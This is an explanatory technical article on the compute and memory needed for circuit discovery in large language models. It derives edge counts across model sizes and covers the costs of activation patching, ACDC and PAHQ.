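# The computational cost of finding circuits in language models with billions of parameters

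## Circuits, patching and how computing cost is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. One of its central tasks is circuit discovery, which means finding the small part of a language model that does a particular thing, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 117 million parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that fix its behaviour). Models in everyday use have billions. The same searches take much more computation on these models because each test requires more of it and there are many more connections to test.

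### The residual stream and its edges

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. After the last layer, a final matrix turns each token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. From here on, "component" means one attention head or one MLP.

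Each component adds its output to the vector that reaches it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Attention heads also add their outputs separately, although this is hard to see in ordinary code, which stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block and adding the products gives the same answer.

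If every component adds to the stream, then the input of any later component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

$$y_i = f_i\left(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\right)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding, $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component and $f_i$ is the computation that component $i$ performs. Each term in the bracket is an edge: the contribution of one component's output to the input of a later one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) spells out the resulting graph for GPT-2 small. A head receives edges from every component in the preceding layers, an MLP receives those and also edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives edges from everything. A head in the second layer therefore connects to an MLP in the eleventh as directly as to one in the third,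 which is why the number of edges grows so much faster than the number of components.

Before a component uses the sum, the transformer rescales it (layer normalisation) by a factor that depends on all the terms. The edges are still well defined as terms of the sum, but their effects are not fully independent. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, leaves the rescaling out of its equations for simplicity, as many interpretability papers do.

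Researchers can also choose how finely to draw the graph. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from its input. The query and key determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value determines what information it moves. Bhaskar and colleagues follow a common convention and give each of the three its own incoming edges, which triples the number of edges into every head. Finer graphs locate a computation more precisely but take more compute to search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the circuit a search returns depends on how researchers define the graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure success.

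### Corrupted inputs and activation patching

Bhaskar and colleagues give this example of a prompt: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana", the indirect object. A circuit for this task is a subset of the model's components and edges that reproduces the behaviour. Researchers usually measure how well it does so with the logit difference, which is the logit of "Juana" minus the logit of "Kristi". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which made this task standard, reports a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

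Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero and checking whether the score falls gives noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output even when the head contributes nothing specific to the task. A better replacement is the head's activation (its output on a given prompt) from a corrupted input, a minimally changed prompt that calls for a different answer. If the second sentence begins "Juana gave it to", the grammar, the mango and the bar stay the same, but the answer is now "Kristi". A head that tracks who is giving has different activations on the two versions, so swapping one for the other changes the score. The swap changes little for a head that responds only to the bar, because its activations are much the same.

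The corrupted input therefore determines what the search can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the options for this task. Swapping the giver and the receiver, as above, locates the components that carry the value and position of the indirect object. Using new names but keeping the pattern of repetition locates the components that represent the names. Changing every name, so that none repeats, reveals all the components involved, and they suggest it more for confirming a circuit than for exploring. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupted prompts that could also serve as clean examples of the task, because they keep the model's internal activations within their normal range.

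With the two prompts in hand, activation patching takes three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and see how far the logit difference moves.

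The first two runs can be reused for every component, but each additional test requires another forward pass. The number of these passes largely determines the compute needed to search a whole model.

Patching can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose a third component responds only if heads A and B both deliver the right signal. Corrupting either head breaks the behaviour, so patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds both. Restoring only one head in the corrupted run has no effect, because the other is still wrong. If either head is enough by itself, corrupting one in the clean run has no effect and the search misses both, whereas restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back. A researcher who wants to catch both arrangements has to do both sets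 of runs.

To test an edge instead of a component, researchers use a narrower version, path patching. It replaces only the term that component $i$ adds to the input of component $j$, and leaves what $i$ sends everywhere else alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the effect of an edge on a prompt $x$ as

$$s_{ij}(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where $M$ is the score, $f$ is the model and $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement value on the edge $e_{ij}$. In GPT-2 small, 156 patched runs per prompt cover every component, while the edges number in the thousands even by the coarsest count.

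### Faithfulness

To check whether a list of important edges works as a circuit, researchers patch everything outside it at the same time and compare the output with the full model's. The closeness of the two outputs is the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. When they replaced the other heads' activations with their averages on sentences with three unrelated names, the logit difference fell from 3.56 by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They left all the MLPs in place, so the circuit explains only the role of the attention heads.

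Other studies compare the whole distribution over next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Bhaskar and colleagues state the goal of circuit discovery in these terms:

$$\arg\min_{C}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_C)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c$$

The goal is to find, among all circuits $C$ that drop at least a fraction $c$ of the edges in the full graph $G$, the one whose output diverges least from the model's, averaged over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. A graph with $E$ edges has $2^E$ subgraphs, which is too many to try, so every practical method approximates the answer.

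Checking whether a finished circuit is faithful takes little compute, about as much as a single patching experiment per prompt. Finding out what the circuit leaves out takes more. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. A smaller circuit without these backup heads was still faithful, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model. They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still agree. The number of such sets is again exponential, so they tested only a sample. Random sets produced no serious disagreement, but a greedy search, which built up a set head by head to make the disagreement as large as possible, found a disagreement of 3.09, or 87% of the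 model's original logit difference.

### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Almost all the computation in a transformer is multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, N is the number of parameters that a token uses.

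The rule omits the work of comparing tokens inside the attention heads, which grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives that work as T/(8D) of the rest, for a text of T tokens and a residual stream D numbers wide. Circuit studies use short prompts, so the omitted part is small. Bhaskar and colleagues used 64 tokens for GPT-2, and at that length the omitted part would be about 0.2% in a model with a width of 4,096.

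Several methods also need gradients, which give the change in the output for a small change in some internal number. A backward pass computes them, working from the output towards the input. At each weight matrix it normally performs two products, each taking as many FLOPs as the forward product. One gives the gradient for the weights, which training uses to update them. The other gives the gradient for the activations that entered the matrix, which the pass needs to continue to earlier layers. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOPs per token, and the forward and backward passes together take 6N, which is also the figure that EleutherAI, a research group, gives for training. Epoch AI counted operations in a small network and found that the two-to-one ratio of backward to forward FLOPs does not hold in the first layer, because there are no earlier layers to pass a gradient to.

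Circuit discovery leaves the model's weights frozen, so it can skip the first of the two products. The backward pass then takes about 2N operations, the same as a forward pass. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same count to a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, and finds that it uses slightly more than two thirds of the compute of ordinary training.

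| Pass over one 64-token prompt | FLOPs per token | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2N | 1.0 × 10¹² | 9.0 × 10¹² |
| Backward, weights frozen | 2N | 1.0 × 10¹² | 9.0 × 10¹² |
| Backward, weights in training | 4N | 2.0 × 10¹² | 17.9 × 10¹² |

Studies more often report GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) in use for one hour. Converting between FLOPs and GPU-hours requires the processor's actual speed. A processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could run about 1.4 million of the 8-billion-parameter forward passes in an hour. *How To Scale Your Model* explains that reaching such speeds requires large matrix products, because the arithmetic in a product grows faster than the data the processor must fetch for it. In a search that feeds in short prompts one at a time, the processor can spend most of its time waiting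 for data. FLOP counts are a fairer way to compare methods because GPU-hours also depend on how well the code is written.

### Three kinds of GPU memory

Memory often sets the limit before compute does. Weight memory is the space needed to store a model's parameters. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB and one with 70 billion needs 140 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) also calculates 140 GB for Meta's Llama 3 70B, and NVIDIA lists a minimum of 138 GB. The GPUs in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments had 80 GB each, so the smaller model fits on one with 64 GB left over, while the larger needs at least two just to hold its weights.

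Activation memory holds the intermediate results of a run. A plain forward pass can discard most of them as it goes, but a backward pass uses them again. How To Scale Your Model estimates roughly 20 stored vectors per layer for each token. For a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, that is about 21 MB per token at 16 bits, or 1.3 GB for one 64-token prompt and 43 GB for a batch of 32. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the results and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which takes more FLOPs. Patching also uses activation memory, since the saved outputs from the corrupted run must stay available.

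Optimiser memory is needed only when a method trains something. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every trainable number, and each number also has a gradient. If all three are stored in 32 bits, they add 12 bytes per parameter, or 96 GB for the full training of an 8-billion-parameter model. If the model's weights are frozen, only the numbers that the method itself trains need this memory. Training one number for each of the 3.9 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, would take less than 50 MB, while training a new network for every layer would take much more.

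### The families of methods

The methods differ mainly in which of these computational demands they make. Testing edges one at a time, as the ACDC algorithm does, measures each effect directly but requires a patched forward pass for every test. Gradient methods, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), use a linear approximation to estimate the effects of all edges together from a few forward and backward passes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that offers both approaches, identifies this approximation as the main difference between them. Learned-mask methods attach a trainable number between 0 and 1 to each edge or component and use an optimiser to choose which ones to keep. Other methods replace heads and MLPs with trained features, which are easier to interpret but require additional networks to learn them from the model's activations first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand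 Instructions?* (2026) describes the resulting circuit maps as partial. Methods without patching trace influence through the model's own neurons or through activations recorded during ordinary runs.

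## How the number of edges grows with model size

A search over edges has to classify every edge in the graph as inside or outside the circuit, so the number of edges determines the size of the search, whatever the method. That number depends on how many layers and attention heads the model has. The parameter count affects it only indirectly, and a model with more parameters can have fewer edges.

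### Deriving the count

In a model with L layers, each containing H heads and one MLP, layer i (counting from 0) has 1 + i(H + 1) sources, namely the embedding and the H + 1 components in each of the i earlier layers. If each head's query, key and value receive separate edges, the layer's heads receive 3H(1 + i(H + 1)) edges in total. The MLP receives one edge from each source and H more from the heads in its own layer. The model's output receives L(H + 1) + 1 edges.

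Adding up the sources over all the layers gives

$$S = \sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\bigl(1 + i(H+1)\bigr) = L + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

The heads account for 3H × S edges and the MLPs for S + LH. With the output's edges, the total is

$$E = (3H+1)\,S + LH + L(H+1) + 1$$

For GPT-2 Small, L and H are both 12, so S is 870 and E is 37 × 870 + 144 + 156 + 1 = 32,491. Of these edges, 49 enter the first layer and 5,340 enter the last. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, rounds the total to 32,000. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026), which is about finding the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, gives the exact figure. Its counts for three larger models also match the formula.

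In large models, most edges connect one attention head to another. There are about 3H × H × L²/2 of these, or 1.5H²L². Since HL is the total number of heads in the model, the number of edges is roughly 1.5 times the square of the number of heads.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Edges (E) | 1.5 × heads² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 12 × 12 | 144 | 32,491 | 31,104 |
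| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 × 32 | 512 | 386,713 | 393,216 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 × 25 | 1,200 | 2,235,025 | 2,160,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1,592,881 | 1,572,864 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 3,877,661 | 3,840,000 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 39,667,961 | 39,321,600 |

The number of edges grows quadratically with both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. Doubling the layers of GPT-2 Small would raise its edge count to 134,245, about four times as many. Doubling the heads in each layer instead would give 121,915, slightly less than four times as many. Doubling both would give 506,629, nearly sixteen times as many. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) give the same sum in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* and call the growth quartic because they add the exponents for heads and layers.

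Bhaskar and colleagues, whose Edge Pruning method learns which edges to keep, list a slightly lower count for CodeLlama-13B. Their table gives 3,872,820 edges, although their text gives 3.88 million. The table's count is 4,841 lower than the formula's, which is exactly the number of edges that leave the embedding (4,800 to the inputs of the 1,600 heads, 40 to the MLPs and one to the output), so the table probably omits the embedding as a source. The difference is about 0.1%, too small to affect any estimate of compute.

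### Why GPT-2 XL has more edges than Llama-3-8B

Llama-3-8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but 29% fewer edges. It has fewer heads (1,024 against 1,200), but they are larger and work with vectors of 128 numbers instead of 64.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. A layer of a GPT-2 model has about 12d² weights, where d is the width of the residual stream, and d equals the number of heads times the width h of each head. The whole model then has N ≈ 12LH²h² parameters, apart from its embeddings. Putting this into E ≈ 1.5H²L² gives

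$$E \approx \frac{N L}{8h^2}$$

For a given number of parameters and layers, doubling the width of each head cuts the number of edges to a quarter. GPT-2 XL also has more layers than Llama-3-8B (48 versus 32), which further increases its number of edges.

The reversal is even larger in the Pythia models, a family of different sizes that interpretability researchers often use. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) lists 384 heads for the 410-million-parameter model and only 128 for the 1-billion-parameter model. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the smaller model has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, and the larger has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The larger model's heads are therefore 256 numbers wide, compared with 64 in the smaller model. The formula gives roughly 230,000 edges for the smaller model and fewer than 28,000 for the larger, which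 is fewer than GPT-2 Small has.

When head width stays the same, the number of edges grows faster than the number of parameters. Llama-3-70B, which has the same head width as Llama-3-8B, has about nine times as many parameters and 25 times as many edges.

Testing all the edges of GPT-2 XL would still take less compute than testing those of Llama-3-8B, because each forward pass through GPT-2 XL takes about a fifth as much.

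### What counts as a node

All these figures assume that a node is a head or an MLP and that a head has three inputs. Conmy and colleagues also mention finer graphs, with single neurons as nodes or a separate copy of each node at every token position. The choice of graph changes the count by several orders of magnitude:

| Definition of the graph | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One input per head | 543,281 | 13.4 million |
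| Separate queries, shared keys and values | 805,681 | 16.7 million |
| Separate query, key and value for every head | 1,592,881 | 39.7 million |
| The same, repeated at 16 token positions | 25.5 million | 635 million |
| Pairs of MLP neurons in different layers | 102 billion | 2.6 trillion |

Some papers describe the three-input graph differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) splits each head into four nodes, for the key, query, value and output. Including the links from a head's key, query and value nodes to its own output node would add three edges per head to the counts above, or 432 edges in GPT-2 Small.

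Llama 3 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. Each layer of Llama-3-70B has 64 heads but only 8 keys and 8 values, so it has 64 + 8 + 8 = 80 attention inputs instead of 192. The number of sources stays the same because every head still adds its own output to the residual stream. Replacing 3H with 80 in the formula reduces the total number of edges from 39.7 million to 16,654,201.

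Wu and Barez's figure for Llama-3-8B, 1,592,881 edges, is based on a graph in which each of the 32 heads in a layer has its own key and value, although the model computes only 8 of each. A search on that graph can change what an earlier component contributes to one head's key without changing the key of the three heads that share it. The model cannot do this, because all four heads use the same key. Sharing keys and values in the graph makes it smaller and closer to the real computation, but the number of edges still grows quadratically. The reduction is at most about two thirds, because each head keeps its own query.

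The ordinary graph has one edge from a given attention head to a given MLP regardless of prompt length, so an edge in the circuit is included at every token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) argues that this hides many differences between positions, and gives each component a separate node at each one. Its method, PEAP, adapts edge attribution patching to this larger graph. On prompts for the indirect-object task, the graph averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. The Llama-3-8B average rises to 33.8 million on longer prompts that test for gender bias.

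Most of this increase comes from repeating the ordinary graph at each token position. Sixteen copies of Llama-3-8B's ordinary graph have 25.5 million edges, close to the average for the indirect-object prompts. The graph also needs edges between positions to represent attention. Haklay and colleagues connect each head at one position to the same head at other positions, with up to three edges for each pair of positions. The number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt length, but at 16 tokens Llama-3-8B has only about 0.4 million of these edges. They would equal the repeated edges in number at around 1,000 tokens.

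The extra edges improve the circuits. An edge can push the output one way at one token and the opposite way at another, so its scores cancel when researchers add them up. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's edges with and without this cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% were different. Changing the sample of prompts changed only 3.9%. On a task about comparing years, their position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Finding these smaller circuits requires scoring many more edges, because the full graph is larger.

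The method also groups tokens into spans with the same role, such as "first name" or "place", which reduces the number of separate decisions. A hand-made scheme for the indirect-object task has nine spans. The method still scores edges at every token, then adds the scores within each span and chooses the circuit from a graph with nine positions. Grouping tokens also lets it combine prompts of different lengths.

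Each MLP in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons, the values it computes before projecting back to the residual stream. The model's 32 layers form 496 pairs, and each pair of layers gives 14,336² pairs of neurons. The total is about 102 billion, or 64,000 times the number of edges between components. Storing a 16-bit score for each pair of neurons would take 204 GB, more than the weights of Llama-3-70B.

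A search that chooses neurons first doesn't have to score all these pairs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same dimensions. They treat each neuron at each token position as a separate node and keep the nodes with the highest scores. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on a test of subject–verb agreement. A set of 200 nodes has at most 19,900 pairs, so tracing the connections among them takes little computation. The same approach works for trained features, whose dictionaries can be larger than an MLP's set of neurons but have only a few active entries on any prompt.

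### Leaving out long-range edges

The number of edges grows quadratically with depth because components receive input from distant layers. If each component received input only from nearby layers, the count would grow in proportion to the number of layers. Wei and colleagues tried a partial version of this on two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. Their search had removed most of the edges from early layers into queries and keys anyway, so they let queries, keys and values receive edges from only the two most recent layers and kept all edges into the MLPs. The count then grows as H²L + HL² instead of H²L². For Llama-3-70B, their formula would give about 2.2 million edges instead of 39.7 million.

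In a test of recognising consonants, the circuit's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 71.3% in HuBERT but rose from 81.2% to 83.6% in Wav2Vec 2.0. When Wei and colleagues also removed the early edges into the MLPs, HuBERT's accuracy fell to 8.3%. They report that cutting only the attention inputs also gave the best balance in two language models, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that this holds at 70 billion parameters. The rule also excludes in advance any edge that takes a head's input directly from a much earlier head, however important that edge is.

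### Edges and possible circuits

A model with E edges has 2^E possible circuits, so each extra edge adds one more item to score but doubles the number of possible circuits. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and the number of its possible circuits has 9,781 digits. For Llama-3-70B, the number has about 12 million digits.

Knowing the size of the circuit in advance would help very little. One of the circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B has 1,041 edges. There are more than 10^4,000 ways to choose that many edges from the model's 3.9 million.

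Scoring each edge once takes work at most proportional to E, which is large for a 70-billion-parameter model but feasible. Choosing the best subset of edges is harder because their combined effect is not always the sum of their individual scores. Wu and Barez point out that corrupting two edges together can have a different effect from the sum of corrupting each alone, as happens when one edge is a backup for the other. Testing every pair would take 528 million tests in GPT-2 Small and 1.3 trillion in Llama-3-8B, and would still miss interactions among three or more edges.

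But many of the 2^E subsets are interchangeable. If a circuit includes none of a component's outgoing edges, it makes no difference which of the incoming edges it includes. Different sets of edges can also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for a copying task, found by repeated searches on each of five Pythia models. The searches returned different sets of edges, but tests that exchanged edges and internal activations found no reliable evidence that the circuits within a model worked differently. A search can succeed by finding any one of these circuits, so approximate methods are more promising than the number of subsets suggests, though the edges they return may depend on the run.

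## Testing edges one at a time

ACDC automates work that researchers used to do by hand: patching a connection, checking whether the output changes and deciding whether the connection belongs in the circuit.

### The algorithm

The inputs are a graph of the model, a set of clean prompts with a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold τ. The search that Conmy and colleagues designed has these steps:

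1. Run the model on the clean prompts and record its distributions over next tokens. Run it on the corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
2. Take the full graph as the current circuit and sort its components from output to input.
3. Starting at the output, choose an edge that enters the component and remove it temporarily, which means replacing its contribution with the saved corrupted one. Edges removed earlier stay corrupted.
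4. Run the model in this state and measure the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move back to the next component, and continue until every edge has had its test.

If G is the full model, H the current circuit and e the edge, the condition for removal is

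$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Both terms refer to the current circuit, so the decision about an edge depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. Suppose either of two heads can do a job alone. When ACDC tests the first head's edge, the second head is still working, so the divergence barely changes and ACDC removes the edge. The second head then has no substitute, so ACDC keeps its edge. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer toy transformer like this, and ACDC recovered only one of the two heads. The order of testing can therefore affect the result. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, they found better circuits by testing each layer's heads in increasing order of index, although the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

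The threshold τ determines the size of the circuit. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, with 1,377 edges, a threshold of 0.095 kept 34 edges and gave a divergence of 1.2, while a threshold of 0.005 kept 258 edges and gave a divergence of 0.33. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so researchers usually try several, and each one needs a new search. The threshold also limits only how much each removal can raise the divergence, not the total increase. If each of a thousand removals raises the divergence by slightly less than τ, the total increase can be nearly 1,000τ, and a larger model has many more edges to remove.

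On GPT-2 Small, ACDC agreed well with earlier manual work. For a task about comparing years, it kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had found by hand. For the indirect-object task, a run with a threshold of 0.0575 returned nine heads, all from the known circuit of 26, but missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. A much lower threshold recovered some of those but also added several heads that the manual study had not listed.

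### Cost in larger models

Testing one edge takes about 2N FLOPs per token in a model with N parameters, so testing each of E edges once on T tokens takes about 2NET FLOPs. For GPT-style models, the earlier approximation E ≈ NL/(8h²) makes this about N²LT/(4h²), where L is the number of layers and h is the width of a head. With the same head width, doubling the parameters more than quadruples the FLOPs if the model also gets deeper.

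The table below shows the computation needed to test every edge on 5,000 tokens, or about 78 prompts of 64 tokens. The figures are based on an assumed speed of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU.

| Model | Edges | FLOPs per test | Total FLOPs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,491 | 1.2 × 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.2 million | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 19 |
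| Llama-3-8B | 1.6 million | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 71 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3.9 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | 280 |
| Llama-3-70B | 39.7 million | 7.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 15,400 |

Llama-3-70B has about 1,200 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small, and each pass takes about 600 times as much computation, so the whole search takes about 730,000 times as much. A thousand H100s could finish it in 15 hours, which is feasible for a large laboratory, but that run would cover only one threshold on one task.

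The calculation counts only the model's ordinary matrix products. In a normal pass, all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, which the model computes once. After ACDC has removed some edges, every query, key and value can have a different input. Computing all these inputs from scratch would take one addition per edge for each of the 8,192 numbers in the residual stream. For Llama-3-70B that is 3.2 × 10¹¹ additions per token, more than twice the work of the forward pass. Good code avoids most of these additions by starting from a shared total and correcting it for the edges that differ. The graph with 39.7 million edges also gives each head its own key and value, and computing these separately would add about 13% to the work of each pass.

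Memory is also omitted. Saving every component's full-width output in Llama-3-70B would take 85 MB per token at 16 bits, or about 426 GB for 5,000 tokens, in addition to the memory for the weights. Storing each head's result as 128 numbers, before a matrix expands it to the width of the residual stream, reduces this to about 13 GB, but the multiplication by that matrix must then be repeated whenever the search uses the full-width output.

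The assumed speed is also far above what researchers have measured. Wu and Barez report that ACDC took about five hours on an NVIDIA A100 to find the circuit for a single indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Large, while gradient methods took less than 10 seconds. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, and its 36 layers of 20 heads give it 810,703 edges. If the search tested every edge, each test took about 22 milliseconds. Two passes over a 16-token prompt take about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, so the processor would have averaged roughly 2 × 10¹² operations per second, less than a two-hundredth of the speed in the table. The A100 is an older and slower chip, but most of the gap probably comes from processing one short prompt at a time. Larger models would use the processor more efficiently because their matrices are larger.

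Conmy and colleagues' own run times varied widely even on GPT-2 Small. Finding the nine-head circuit took 8 minutes on an A100 with 50 prompts. That run used the coarser graph with one input per head, which has about 11,600 edges. On the finer graph, some runs that kept more than 10% of the edges took several hours.

### Savings without approximation

Wu and Barez count two forward passes per edge, one with the edge patched and one without. ACDC can skip the unpatched pass because the baseline changes only when the search removes an edge, and the divergence it has just measured then becomes the new baseline. The table above already assumes one pass per test.

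Skipping the layers before the patch saves more. Changing the input of a component in layer 60 has no effect on layers 0 to 59, so a test can start from their saved activations. ACDC works backwards through the model and has not yet removed anything upstream of the component it is testing, so these activations are the same as in the clean run and the search can save them once. Most edges enter late layers, where little of the model remains to run. A test needs only about a third of a forward pass on average over all the edges of Llama-3-70B, which lowers the estimate from 15,400 to about 5,200 H100-hours. Using the graph with shared keys and values, which has 16.7 million edges, reduces it to about 2,200.

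Computing the new input to the receiving component doesn't require a forward pass either. The input is a sum, so the code can subtract the clean contribution and add the corrupted one. *How to do patching fast* presents AutoCircuit, a software library whose edge-patching method is much faster than the usual approach of attaching a function to each component to intercept its activations.

Batching doesn't change the number of FLOPs, but it keeps the processor busier. Running many prompts together is always exact, and so is running many edge tests together if the search scores each edge against the full model, because those tests are independent. ACDC's tests depend on earlier decisions, so testing six edges against the same circuit and then removing several of them can give a different result from testing them one at a time. A batch can instead contain successive removals (the circuit without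 edge 1, then without edges 1 and 2, and so on), which gives the same results as ACDC up to the first edge that the search keeps. With 68 edges kept out of about 32,000, most batches would contain no such edge.

If ACDC has removed every edge leaving a head, that head can no longer affect the output, so the search can drop all its incoming edges without testing them. This saves the most tests when the circuit is small.

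Researchers can also test whole components first, then search for edges only among those that matter. Llama-3-70B has 5,200 heads and MLPs, and testing each on 5,000 tokens would take about two H100-hours. If a tenth of the heads and all the MLPs were kept, about 475,000 edges would remain. Testing those would take 185 H100-hours, or about 60 with saved upstream activations. Each measurement is still exact, but the final circuit may differ from the one a full edge search would find. A head can look unimportant when it is removed alone if other heads compensate for it, and the first round would then discard it along with all its edges.

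### Lower precision for the untested parts

Storing numbers in fewer bits also reduces the compute needed for each pass. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, first tried simply rounding all of ACDC's weights and activations from 32 bits to 8, which failed almost completely. They compared the edges each search found with a hand-made circuit across many thresholds, then scored the search by the area under the resulting curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect-object task, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.53.

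Wang and colleagues trace the failure to two effects of rounding. The 8-bit format they used has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits. The first effect is underflow, in which a number too small for the format becomes zero. They put the limit at 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. The format can represent somewhat smaller numbers with fewer significant digits, down to about 0.002, but ACDC's thresholds go as low as 0.001. An edge's effect can therefore be rounded to zero before the search compares it with the threshold.

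The other effect is that addition loses mantissa bits. With three mantissa bits, the next available value after 16 is 18, so adding 0.9 to 16 gives 16. The residual stream is a long sum, and patching one edge changes only one of its terms. If the rest of the sum is large, rounding can erase the change.

Both problems concern the edge under test, and ACDC tests one edge at a time. PAHQ (Per Attention Head Quantization) therefore uses 32-bit precision only for the head that the edge comes from. It uses 8 bits for the other heads and a 16-bit format for everything outside attention. It keeps the 8-bit weights on the GPU and the 32-bit copies in the computer's main memory. This saves GPU memory, but PAHQ has to copy a new set of weights to the GPU whenever the search reaches a new head.

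These transfers could easily cancel the gain, but the next edge is known in advance, so PAHQ can load the next head's weights early. It runs three streams on the GPU in parallel, one loading weights, one computing all the heads in 8 bits and one computing the chosen head in 32 bits. It then replaces that head's 8-bit result with the 32-bit one and converts everything to 32 bits for the rest of the attention calculation. When transfer and computation overlap, they take roughly as long as the slower of the two rather than their sum. On GPT-2, PAHQ took 20 minutes, compared with 94 when Wang and colleagues turned off all the overlapping. Ordinary ACDC took 99 minutes, so PAHQ saves very little time without the overlapping.

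| Model, indirect-object task | ACDC | Plain 8-bit | PAHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99:18 min, 6.23 GB | 27:47 min, 4.15 GB | 20:36 min, 4.24 GB |
| Four-layer attention-only model | 4:03 min, 3.30 GB | 1:17 min, 1.96 GB | 1:01 min, 2.11 GB |
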